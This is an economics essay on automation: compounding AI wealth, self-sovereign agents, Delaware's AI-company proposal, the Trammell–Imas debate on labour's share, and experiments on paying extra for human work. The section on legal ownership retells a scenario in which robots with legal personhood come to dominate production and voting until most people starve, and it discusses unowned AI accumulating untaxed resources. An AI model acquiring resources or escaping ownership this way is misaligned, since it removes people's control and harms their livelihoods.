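After 50 years the saver has about 97% of their joint wealth, though she took nothing from the other owner and neither of them changed their habits. The share of their joint income that they spend has fallen by almost two-thirds, because most of the income now goes to the person who spends only a small share of it. The saver doesn't have to live frugally forever. She spends only a fifth as much as the other owner in the first year, but she overtakes him after about 23 years and spends nearly seven times as much by year 50.

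Real fortunes grow less smoothly. Heirs spend money, founders give it away, governments tax it, and returns fall as capital becomes plentiful. In this example, an annual tax of about 7% on only the saver's wealth would keep the two owners' wealth equal. But if machines did all the work, returns might stay high for longer than people are used to.

An AI system that owned itself would save even more. It would pay for its own upkeep, but it wouldn't need to buy a house or leave money to children who might spend it. If it started with the same wealth as each of the two owners and reinvested its entire 20% return, it would hold about 69% of the combined wealth of all three after 50 years. The human saver would have about 30%, and the other owner less than 1%.

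### Agents that buy for people and agents that buy for themselves

An AI agent that spends money isn't necessarily a new customer. Suppose a man tells an agent to keep his kitchen stocked for $150 a week. The agent may choose the brands and place the orders, but it is spending his money on his food, and the spending stops if he cancels the instruction. The demand is still his, so the grocer loses a customer if the man loses his income.

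Now suppose that another agent earns fees by writing software and spends them on computing power to keep itself running, and that nobody has the right to the surplus. The companies that rent it computing power now have a customer that spends on its own behalf rather than a person's, and they would have less to lose if human customers became poor.

Many agents would fall somewhere in between. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of an agent that runs a vending machine. It needs stock and will try to get more, but it orders crisps only because people buy them, so human demand still drives its purchases.

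The number of transactions agents make is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are. *The Agent Economy* notes that software can negotiate millions of contracts a day worth a tenth of a cent each, which no person could do. But a million such contracts total only $1,000, and all of them might be part of one person's holiday booking. The national accounts don't separate out what agents buy for people either, because a household purchase counts as consumption whoever places the order.

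AI agents that spend their own money still seemed mostly a prospect in 2026. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that acquires the resources for its own operation without human involvement. It calls such agents an emerging possibility and describes the remaining technical gaps. AI agents have improved quickly, so those gaps may soon close. The law may be a bigger obstacle, because an agent that can't own anything depends on somebody else's bank account.

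If AI agents became rich, people might hope to sell things to them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade between people and AI agents, and finds that superintelligent agents more powerful than everyone else bring no economic benefit to people or to weaker AI agents in any equilibrium. This is surprising because in the standard theory of trade, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. It is only a model, but it shows that wealthy machines wouldn't automatically be good customers.

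### Whether an AI system can own property

In the United States, an AI system can't currently own property, but it may be able to run a company that does. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) mentions a 2023 paper in *Science* which argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents this. In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, an AI company, proposed formally allowing it. Their "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, would let an AI agent run a business day to day under official supervision. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name.

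Delaware matters because more than a million businesses register there, but the plan has met resistance. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the state's governor on October 26 to ask for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Delaware was still considering the proposal in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). By contrast, a Kentucky legislator plans a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

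Even the Delaware plan wouldn't make an AI agent an owner. Each AIC would have one member, either a human or a corporation, so Alexander's chain of ownership would remain legally intact, though it might be weak in practice. The member could be a company owned by another company, and the people at the end of the chain might not know what the agent was buying, but they would still have a legal claim on the company.

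Some owners might give up that claim deliberately. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) quotes Cowen's suggestion that people could program an AI to do their bidding, renounce ownership of it and enjoy its services tax-free. The paper warns that if unowned AI pays no tax, there will be more and more of it. Suppose an owned and an unowned system start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year, but the owned one pays a quarter of its return in tax. If both reinvest the rest, the unowned system will be about eight times as rich after 50 years. The paper also asks who owns the new agents that an autonomous agent creates, and who should receive their income. An agent that does its former owner's bidding still spends to satisfy a human, but the agents it creates might not.

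AI companies could multiply very fast if the law allowed them. Claudio Zucca points out in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could spread a business across many of them, each with so little money that anyone it harmed could recover little. Hoel and Aguirre, in *The Rights Monster* (2026), think that giving frontier AI systems legal personhood would be disastrous. They recommend, among other things, keeping AI under the control of natural persons (human beings) and requiring registration.

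*How to Count AIs* suggests a possible benefit of letting AI agents act through their own corporations, which it calls A-corps. An agent needs its corporation's resources to pursue its goals, so anyone who can take those resources away has leverage over what it does. This seems right as long as courts can find the money and enforce their rulings. The arrangement would also give people a form of power over AI agents that doesn't depend on being their customers.

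Another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories shows how legal ownership could go badly wrong. People come to see robots as friends, and more and more governments grant the robots rights. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and a majority of voters in some places. Eventually solar panels for machines earn more than farmland, and most people starve. The story begins around 2030, and each step is open to doubt. But the robots don't need to hate anyone for this to happen, and people's spending doesn't protect them once it is a small part of the market.

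### AI investment and household spending in 2026

Recent US growth gives a rough idea of how far investment can replace household spending as a source of demand. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Consumer spending contributed only 0.37 percentage points of that and private investment contributed 1.35, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026). Private investment includes housing and inventories as well as AI, so the 1.35 figure is too broad to measure AI's contribution.

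In the third quarter, by contrast, consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8% and business investment at 12.7%, with investment in information processing equipment up 37.4%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Investment grew much faster, but household spending is several times larger. If household spending makes up around 70% of GDP, its 3.8% growth added about 2.7 points, most of the quarter's 3.4%. Other parts of the economy, such as housing and trade, pulled the total down.

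Estimates of AI's overall share of growth are less certain. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) covers an August report which found that AI could be driving about a third of growth. FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives a narrower official figure, with information processing equipment adding 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024. Imports complicate both estimates, because a chip made in Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output.

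Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI also drove much of the rise in consumption. Total wages rose only 0.6% over the year after inflation, too little to support such strong spending. He thinks people drew partly on savings, but that the main cause was probably richer households spending some of their stock market gains. If so, the economy already relied partly on customers whose extra money didn't come from wages. He also finds that AI was drawing construction workers and other resources away from the rest of the economy. Investment in buildings other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025.

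Companies are building data centres because they expect people, and firms that sell to people, to pay for AI, so none of this amounts to a closed machine economy. Such an economy would show up in the statistics as investment that kept growing for years while household spending shrank.

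## How much of a rich economy could go to human-made goods

In a fully automated economy, people with money may still want things that only other people can provide. A robot might play every note of a piano recital perfectly and still disappoint an audience that wanted a human pianist. Philip Trammell calls a good "human-intrinsic" if it would become a different good when a machine provided it. If buyers spent much of their income on human-intrinsic goods, the people who provided them could earn a large share of national income.

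In 2026, Trammell and Alex Imas publicly disagreed about how likely this is. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published in March by the research organisation Forethought, shows how even a mild taste for human-intrinsic goods could keep the labour share high, but argues that it probably won't. Imas responds to it in *What will be scarce?*, where he expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy in which a person's involvement is part of the product's value. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as musicians and tailors.

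### Why spending might move towards people

Imas starts with farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on manufactured goods, and later on services. Workers moved into those industries. Imas expects AI to make most other products cheap in the same way.

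Cheaper goods change what people spend on in two ways. Suppose a household spends $600 a month on manufactured goods and $400 on services such as lessons and meals out, and then the price of goods halves. If the household buys 20% more goods, it spends $360 on them and has $640 left for services, which rise from 40% to 64% of its budget. Part of the change is a price effect. Goods are now cheaper compared with services, but the household buys only a few more of them, so it spends less on them. The rest is an income effect. The household is better off, as if it had received a pay rise, and better-off households spend a larger share of their money on services.

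The difference matters because price effects depend on services staying expensive. If machines made everything cheaper at the same rate, there would be no price effect, but people would still be richer and would move their spending towards whatever richer people like. When a service still needs people, both effects work together, because its price also rises relative to everything else. Economists call this rise Baumol's cost disease. Imas thinks it would be welcome in an automated economy, because expensive human services would keep people in work.

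Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) for the size of the two effects. The paper fits a model of demand to data from 39 countries since the Second World War and also estimates how American households' spending responds to their total budget. When the budget rises by 10%, the average household spends about 12% more on services, 8% more on manufactured goods and 4% more on farm products.

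Imas quotes a paper's estimate that income effects account for over 75% of structural change, meaning the movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, and the 2020 version gives over 73%. In the paper's model, price effects alone account for 2% of the predicted shift within countries between agriculture and manufacturing, and for 27% of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services, which leaves the 73%. The economist Timo Boppart, using a different model and US data, found that price and income effects mattered about equally.

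Either way, these results cover services in general, which include insurance and phone contracts as well as nursing. Imas's argument depends on the more specific claim that richer people spend a larger share of their money on other people's work. He points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

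*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) provides better evidence. Hubmer calculated the share of each product's price that goes to labour anywhere in its supply chain. For a car, this includes the wages of the people who made its steel. He then matched these shares to household spending. In a 2018 version of the paper, labour's share of spending is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th.

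So economic growth should raise the labour share by making people richer. In Hubmer's *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”*, shifts in spending between products added 2.1 percentage points to the US labour share between 1982 and 2012. But over the same period equipment became much cheaper, firms used more of it in place of workers, and the labour content of individual products fell, which subtracted 9.9 points. In his model of the three decades before 1982, the two effects almost cancelled out, adding 3.3 points and subtracting 3.5.

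The general growth of services is not necessarily good news for workers. When Hubmer divides consumer spending into just manufactured goods and services in the supplement, the link between income and labour content almost disappears, because the two sectors use similar amounts of labour. The link shows up only in finer categories.

*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the products richer households favour use more high-skilled and low-skilled work. It estimates that income growth, by shifting spending toward these products, accounts for about a quarter of the rise in high-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016, and about half of the rise in low-skilled workers' share.

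None of these studies measures demand for human involvement itself. Labour makes up 79% of the price of education in Hubmer's data, but it also makes up 77% of the price of warehousing and delivery, and few people care whether a person packed their parcel. In a fully automated economy, the warehouse wages would disappear, and the only education wages left would be the part of the 79% that parents and students pay because they want a human teacher. Nobody knows how large that part is.

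Imas says that the relational sector can remain a substantial part of a rich country's economy even if labour's share of income falls. This is more modest than claiming that people will always find new work. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have grown by making the kinds of goods that machines would make cheaply.

### How a mild preference could take over the economy

Trammell begins by making the case for labour as strong as he can. He imagines buyers who want two things, goods that machines provide (K) and services that people provide (L). Their utility, a number for how well off they are, is

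u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

These buyers can get at most 10 units of utility from machine-made goods, however many they have, and at most 1 from human services, so they could live well without any human services. Since the number of people is limited, L stays at 1 while K grows.

Market prices are proportional to what one more unit of each thing is worth to buyers. One more unit of human services is worth e^−1, or about 0.37, at every stage, while one more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^−K, which shrinks quickly as K grows. When K is 1, a unit of human services trades for only a tenth of a unit of machine-made goods, and labour receives about 9% of spending. When K is 5, it trades for about 5.5 units, and labour receives 52%. When K is 10, it trades for about 810 units, and labour receives 99%. Labour's share rises because buyers have so many machine-made goods that one more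 is worth very little to them, even though the services have not improved.

Labour is also a luxury in this model. At the prices that hold when K is 5, a person with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services. The average person spends about half of her budget on them, and a very rich person spends around five-sixths. Spending across people in this economy would show the same pattern that Imas sees in American data.

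Trammell thinks standard economic models underrate this possibility. Most of them treat everything an economy makes as a single good, output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labour keeps a high share of income only if both consumer goods and machines still need it. But machines might build more machines without human help while people still wanted human company. The faster the machines multiplied, the more valuable human company would become relative to machines.

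Computing shows that a good can become abundant while its share of the economy shrinks. The world's supply of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet spending on computing has been falling as a share of the economy, as Trammell and Patel discuss in the interview with Imas. Trammell's gloomy version of Moore's law is that computation loses half its value every 18 months. Patel adds that AI may have ended this trend, because renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more in 2026 than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. People had found new uses for computing faster than manufacturers could increase the supply.

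### What new products do to the result

Trammell's main objection to his own model is that it keeps the list of products fixed. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers, because a song would still take as much singing as ever. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because people kept inventing products like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace.

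To allow for this, Trammell replaces the fixed 10 with a ceiling N that rises as people invent things:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L).

If N grows in proportion to K, buyers never get closer to having enough, so one more machine-made good is always worth the same to them. Spending on these goods then grows with their quantity while spending on people stays the same, and labour's share is 1/(1 + K). The last column of the table shows an intermediate case in which N grows only with the square root of K, so a hundredfold increase in goods raises the ceiling tenfold.

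| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share, ceiling fixed at 10 | Labour's share, ceiling equal to K | Labour's share, ceiling equal to √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% | 99% |

Labour's share therefore depends on how fast invention raises the ceiling, not just on whether new products keep appearing. They appear all the time in the last column, and labour still ends up with nearly everything. When K is 100, labour gets 99% with a ceiling of 10, 35% with a ceiling of 20 and 3% with a ceiling of 50. Trammell expects the ceiling to rise quickly because AI would do the inventing as well as the manufacturing. It seems right to me that the ceiling will rise, as it has over a thousand years of history, but that history doesn't show whether it will keep pace with machines that multiply much faster than before.

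In the interview with Patel, Imas accepts that labour's share goes to zero if machine-made products multiply fast enough and human services don't. More kinds of human service would help less than one might expect, because in this model buyers already want far more human attention than they can get, so the number of people limits labour's income. Human services would have to become more valuable per hour, as concerts did with better sound equipment. Trammell doubts that machines would improve human services more than they improved the alternatives.

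The same formulas give the limit on concessions, here the largest share of their machine-made goods that buyers would give up rather than lose human services altogether. This limit is 72% when the ceiling is fixed at 10 and K is 10, but less than 2% when the ceiling equals K and K is 100. Providers of human services could get near these limits only if they all bargained together.

Trammell uses Coca-Cola as an example of a product that has kept its identity but lost market share. The original drink made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than 20% today. The company is even better placed than workers would be, because it can limit its supply to keep the price up, as if every worker in the country belonged to one union. But as Americans bought more soda, rivals invented new drinks rather than just making more of one other drink, and each new drink took some of Coca-Cola's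 customers.

The comparison is imperfect because cola drinkers will often accept another cola, but someone who wants a human therapist may not accept software. The share was also still just under 20% after more than 80 years, and if labour received a fifth of national income, Imas could fairly call that substantial. Trammell would reply that the share has further to fall, and that a single product can keep a fixed share of an economy that grows forever only if nobody ever invents anything people would rather have.

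### Other things that would stay scarce or wanted

Besides human services, Trammell lists other things that would be scarce, including natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, and products protected by patents. Any of them could take a growing share of spending for the same reason that labour does in his first model. In the United States, mining is 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP. If scarcity alone determined who gained, mine owners could expect to do at least as well as musicians.

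Imas agrees that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income. He claims only that human labour would remain one of several scarce things. The relational sector could still be large, but buyers would have many other things to spend an extra dollar on.

Some goods stay valuable because people use them against one another. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither is closer to winning, but neither can afford to stop. Whether such contests take a growing share depends on what decides them. Once both sides have excellent lawyers, the evidence may settle the case, so more lawyers add little and the share falls. In a war that the larger army always wins, one more robot soldier may matter as much when each side has a million as when each had a thousand. Spending on soldiers could then grow without limit. (People also compete for status, which might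 favour human services or might favour owning more machines.)

Some people want things they can never get enough of. A person who wants to live for thousands of years could keep paying for medical research. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible might spend any amount on creating happy artificial minds, if they turn out to be possible. Most people don't have such wants, but those who do would have a strong reason to save. Owners who save more end up with most of the wealth, so in the long run their tastes would affect spending more than those of people who like concerts.

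This is also a problem for the suggestion, repeated by Imas, that what billionaires buy shows what people will buy in the future. He notes that they spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and food picked and cooked by hand. But billionaires spend only a small part of their income. If someone with an income of $1 billion spends $20 million, and 60% of that goes on human services, those services receive 1.2% of her income. She uses the other $980 million to buy assets, and in a fully automated economy that money could pay for factories and data centres that employ nobody.

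### Services that take up time

Human services usually take up the buyer's time as well as her money, and Trammell thinks this may be enough to make people stop wanting them. He gives a second formula, in which L now stands for the fraction of her time that a buyer spends with a human provider:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L.

An hour with a person is worth 1. When K is large, an hour with a machine is worth almost exactly N, the quality of what machines offer. If N is 0.9, the buyer spends all her time with people. If N is 1.1, she spends none with them, even if the human service were free. Trammell compares this to a film that someone would pay not to sit through, and to passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and would turn down a free ride with a human driver.

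Appetite and space also limit demand for human-made goods. Someone who eats a meal cooked by a person has less appetite for a tastier one made by a machine, and a handmade chair takes up room that could go to a more comfortable machine-made one. Some demand may remain, as it has for racehorses, but people keep far fewer horses than when horses were the best transport.

The formula makes the choice look starker than it would be, because it treats a person's tenth hour with a machine as just as good as the first, and people get bored. Someone who had spent all day in a superb simulation might want to see another person in the evening, even if the simulation was better hour for hour. People who no longer had jobs would also have more free time. So the time argument makes it likely that people would spend fewer hours on human services than they could afford, but not that they would spend none.

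The number of jobs that one-to-one services could provide is limited by the time people have to receive them. If half the population worked 40 hours a week giving massages, lessons or therapy to one person at a time, the average person would have to spend 20 hours a week receiving them. If only the richest 1% could pay, and each spent all 112 waking hours of the week with one human provider at a time, they would keep less than 3% of the population in full-time work.

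This limit doesn't apply to work done out of the buyer's sight. A tailor can put 50 hours into a suit that takes an hour to fit, and a musician may have practised for years before a two-hour concert. But one musician can play to thousands of people at once, so audiences need fewer musicians. Anyone who mainly wants human company can also get it from friends and family for free.

### Artisans, nurses and performers

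Industrialisation wiped out many artisans, which seems odd if people value human work. Imas argues that most people bought handmade shirts and chairs because they needed clothes and furniture, so households on tight budgets switched to factory-made ones at a fraction of the price. Once basic goods cost almost nothing, he expects people to spend what they save on things whose maker matters to them.

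This explains the decline, but it also implies that the trend should already be reversing in rich countries, where most households can afford a few handmade things. Imas points to craft brewers and bespoke tailors but gives no figures showing that such trades are growing as a share of spending.

His second reply is that performers and artisans are the wrong examples. In the interview with Patel, he describes a doctor who spends much of her day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. AI could do all of that and make the diagnosis too. If patients would still pay more to hear the result from a person who can comfort them, her job belongs to the relational sector. Imas says education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

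Hubmer's supplement gives a rough idea of how much this wider definition changes. The first two columns below are his averages for 1982 to 2012, and the last is their product.

| Category | Share of US consumer spending | Labour's share of the price | Labour as a share of all consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 17.2% | 75% | 12.9% |
| Hotels, restaurants and other food services | 6.0% | 71% | 4.3% |
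| Education | 2.6% | 79% | 2.1% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.1% | 66% | 0.7% |
| Total | 26.9% | | 20.0% |

On this definition, about a fifth of consumer spending goes to labour in the relational sector, nearly 30 times as much as goes to labour in the arts alone. However, that 20% includes hospital billing, dishwashing and making medical equipment. The figure would be 5% if buyers insisted on a person for only a quarter of the work, and 15% if they did so for three-quarters of it. Trammell regards a labour share below about 5% as little different from zero, because the owners of capital would still have nearly all the influence over the economy. Neither figure is a forecast, since hourly pay could also rise a great deal as everything else became cheap.

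The number of jobs is uncertain too. A doctor who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week with patients could see four times as many if AI did everything else. Unless patients wanted four times as much of doctors' time, hospitals would need fewer doctors, even though each would spend the whole week with patients.

Trammell objected in the comments under Imas's essay that Imas uses "richer" in two senses. A person can be richer than her neighbours, who can choose from the same products, or richer than her ancestors, because new products exist that they couldn't have bought at any price. Only the first clearly leads people to buy more human services. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share of income that goes to performers is still close to zero. Trammell wrote that using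 today's billionaires to predict how tomorrow's middle class will spend is like using a rich man in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 a year spends.

Imas replied that the medieval rich had no machine-made alternatives, whereas today's rich have a huge range and still lean towards human services. That makes the behaviour of today's rich better evidence, but they are choosing among the machines of 2026, and Trammell's point is about machines that nobody has invented yet. Trammell allowed that the relational share, unlike the performers' share, may have risen a lot over the centuries if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational.

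Hubmer's 2018 paper comes close to testing Trammell's objection by comparing households with the same real income in different decades. Within each decade, richer households bought more labour-intensive products. But at any given income, a smaller share of spending went to labour in later decades. Hubmer attributes most of this decline to changes in how firms made each product, and a little to people switching to cheaper, machine-made alternatives. The result favours Trammell, though the data cover only 35 years and the measure of labour includes warehouse workers as well as nurses.

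### What data would decide it

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the question, and that collecting it would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would start with surveys that offer people several versions of the same service, such as a fully automated medical appointment and one in which a human doctor delivers the result. Researchers could vary the prices to work out how much people would pay to keep a person in each task, and how many would switch to the machine as the price difference grew. Adding up the answers would show how much of the work in the 50 million jobs is relational.

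The answers would need to cover large differences in price. In Trammell's first model, the price of human services relative to machine-made goods rises about 8,000-fold as K goes from 1 to 10. A patient who would pay $20 extra for a human doctor today might not pay $2,000 extra, even if she were much richer.

As Patel pointed out, researchers can't survey people about products that don't exist. The best available substitute is to look at how earlier inventions changed spending. Researchers could repeat Hubmer's comparison of households with equal real incomes in different decades, but count only spending on work that buyers want a person to do. If that spending held steady at each level of income as new products arrived, Imas's forecast would look much stronger. If it fell, the forecast would require incomes to grow fast enough to outweigh the shift in spending toward new products. Records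 of how people use their time would also show whether people who get much better machine-made entertainment spend fewer hours with paid human providers or just watch less television.

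## What people pay for human involvement: the experiments

Nobody has yet collected data on the scale Imas wants, but psychologists and economists have run many smaller experiments on how people respond when they learn whether a person or an AI made something. Several test for a human-made premium, the extra amount buyers pay for an otherwise identical good because a person made it. The premium limits how much more makers can charge for handmade goods than machine-made ones sell for. A buyer who would pay $5 more for a handmade bowl will take the machine-made one if the difference is $6.

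People's guesses about what they would pay are unreliable, so the better experiments use real money. Typically, a participant names the most she would pay for an item, and the researchers then draw a price at random. She buys the item at that price if it is below her maximum and keeps her money if it is above. She does best by answering honestly, because she could overpay if her answer is too high and miss a good deal if it is too low.

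### Owning the only copy

In experiments that Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product once they learned that some participants, picked at random, would have no chance to get it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't impress anyone by getting the product, and because the exclusion was random, they couldn't take it as a sign of quality. Imas concludes that people want some things partly because others can't have them.

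A later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel compared how much exclusivity adds to the value of human-made and AI-made art. People bid real money for art prints. Each participant learned that either a person or an AI had made the print, and that it was either the only copy or one of many. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. He thinks people see AI work as something anyone could reproduce at any time, however few copies exist.

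In the interview with Patel, Imas says that "many" meant 500 copies, and that the number of copies didn't affect what people paid for the AI print. This conflicts with the essay, unless the 21% estimate is so imprecise that the true figure might be zero.

Suppose either print would sell for $10 as one of 500 copies. By the essay's figures, the only copy of a print would sell for $14.40 if human-made and $12.10 if AI-made, a human-made premium of 19%. By the interview's account, the AI print would still sell for $10, so the premium would be 44%. In either case, an artist who can sell copies has little reason to make unique works, because two copies at $10 bring in more than one at $14.40.

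Buyers may also care more about which human made something than about whether a human made it. In October 2013, a vendor in Central Park sold canvases by the street artist Banksy without saying who had painted them. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* recounts that the first sale took four hours and that the buyer paid $30 each for two canvases, each worth at least $150,000 on the art market. Passers-by presumably assumed that a person had painted them, so nearly all of the price difference came from Banksy's name.

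A well-known name can also sell art made with AI. A Christie's auction of such art raised $728,784, including $277,200 for one work by Refik Anadol, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). So high prices for famous artists' work are poor evidence that buyers will pay extra for the work of people in general.

### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides better evidence on ordinary creative work. The researchers set up a market for small computer games and asked 296 people to design three games each. Each game started as a plain one, such as a simple version of Tetris, which the designer improved by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent, with no human input and no chance to test the result. The participants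 then acted as buyers and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

Participants offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for other people's. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and 549 new buyers. The professionals' games got better ratings than the amateurs', but buyers still offered more for the AI's games and found them more creative and more fun. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the amateurs had expected their own games to attract offers 9 cents higher than the AI's, and the professionals had expected 17 cents higher.

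Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers would favour human designers if they knew who had designed each game. They showed labels to a randomly chosen group of buyers. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers had noticed the labels, since in the later study they recalled them correctly for 93% of games. Telling some buyers that a human designer would receive whatever they offered didn't raise their offers either.

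The experiment is good evidence against a large premium for human design in casual games, but it doesn't rule out a small one. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the premium could be up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the average offer for a human-designed game. A premium of 7 cents would only just make up for the AI's better designs.

The human designers also worked through an AI coding agent, so buyers were choosing whether AI work should include a person's ideas. Games programmed by hand might have done better. Conlon and Schwardmann add that buyers might pay more if they got to know the designers, and that it is less clear how far the results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books.

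### What people say and what they pay

Although labels made no difference in the games market, they usually matter in experiments that ask for ratings. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped a person write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The researchers tried several ways to reduce the effect, but it persisted. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews similar findings for paintings, music and news headlines.

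In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents also said they would pay more for human creative work. But an experiment that measured both ratings and payments suggests that such answers poorly predict what people actually pay.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half of the readers learned this, while the other half believed Brown had written it. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending.

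The readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Yet they offered almost the same amount of money, about 18 cents, and almost as much work. About 36% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still made no clear difference to payments.

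One explanation is that a low rating costs nothing, so people can use it to express disapproval of AI in general. When they have to pay, they think about how much they want to know what happens next. But the readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment were already halfway through the story when they were asked to pay. People who dislike AI writing might never start a book with an AI label, or might pay extra for a human author if their friends could see them do it.

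Other experiments on behaviour also find little effect of labels. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned laboratory auctions of human and AI pictures, after selecting pictures whose origin people couldn't guess. The title of their 2025 paper on the experiment reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production". Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, whether or not the AI image had a label. Readers were bad at remembering where the picture had come from, so some of them may not have taken in the label.

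The premium doesn't always disappear when people spend real money. It persisted for the art prints in Imas and Mandel's experiment. A print may differ from the ending of a short story because its owner keeps it, looks at it for years and can tell visitors who made it.

### Comparisons and quality

People's answers also depend on whether they see human and AI work side by side. In one exercise from experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as AI-made 62% less. Labeling art as human-made made it seem more valuable only when people saw it alongside art labeled as AI-made.

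*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* tested two ways of measuring whether people prefer human art. In one experiment, 250 people rated pictures on a scale. In the other, 102 people had to choose between two pictures. The results conflicted, and the paper suggests that choices reveal a preference for human art that ratings can miss.

A choice between two pictures shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Someone who would pay one cent more for the human-made picture makes the same choice as someone who would pay $1,000 more. So even if 90% of people chose human-made art, artists might not be able to charge more for it.

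The type of product seems to explain more of the differences between experiments than whether people saw human and AI work side by side. Many buyers in the games market saw labelled games of both kinds and still showed no premium for human involvement. In the art-print experiment, each participant saw only one kind of print, yet people valued the only copy of a human-made print much more than the only copy of an AI-made one.

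Experiments also differ in whether they hold quality equal. Abel and Johnson used the same story for everyone, which isolates the effect of the label. Conlon and Schwardmann let quality vary, as it does in a real market. Both approaches are useful because people can favour human work and still find the AI's work better. According to MIT Sloan, people in a 2023 study preferred the AI's content when they didn't know the source. They favoured content that they knew a human had created, but showed no aversion to AI content. If machines keep improving, the premium for human-made work will have to make up for a growing difference in quality.

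### Comfort and advice

Much of Imas's relational sector consists of care and attention, where quality is hard to separate from the person who provides it. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 participants in which AI wrote sympathetic replies to people's accounts of emotional experiences. Readers found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When people wanted emotional support, they also tended to choose a human over an AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that people felt less heard when a message was labeled as AI.

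Some of the objection may be to the sender's lack of effort. *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* mentions an earlier experiment in which recipients of consoling emails thought less of senders who had supposedly used AI, though people had written all the emails. Part of what makes a friend's message comforting is that she spent ten minutes finding the right words, and a machine can't make that effort for her.

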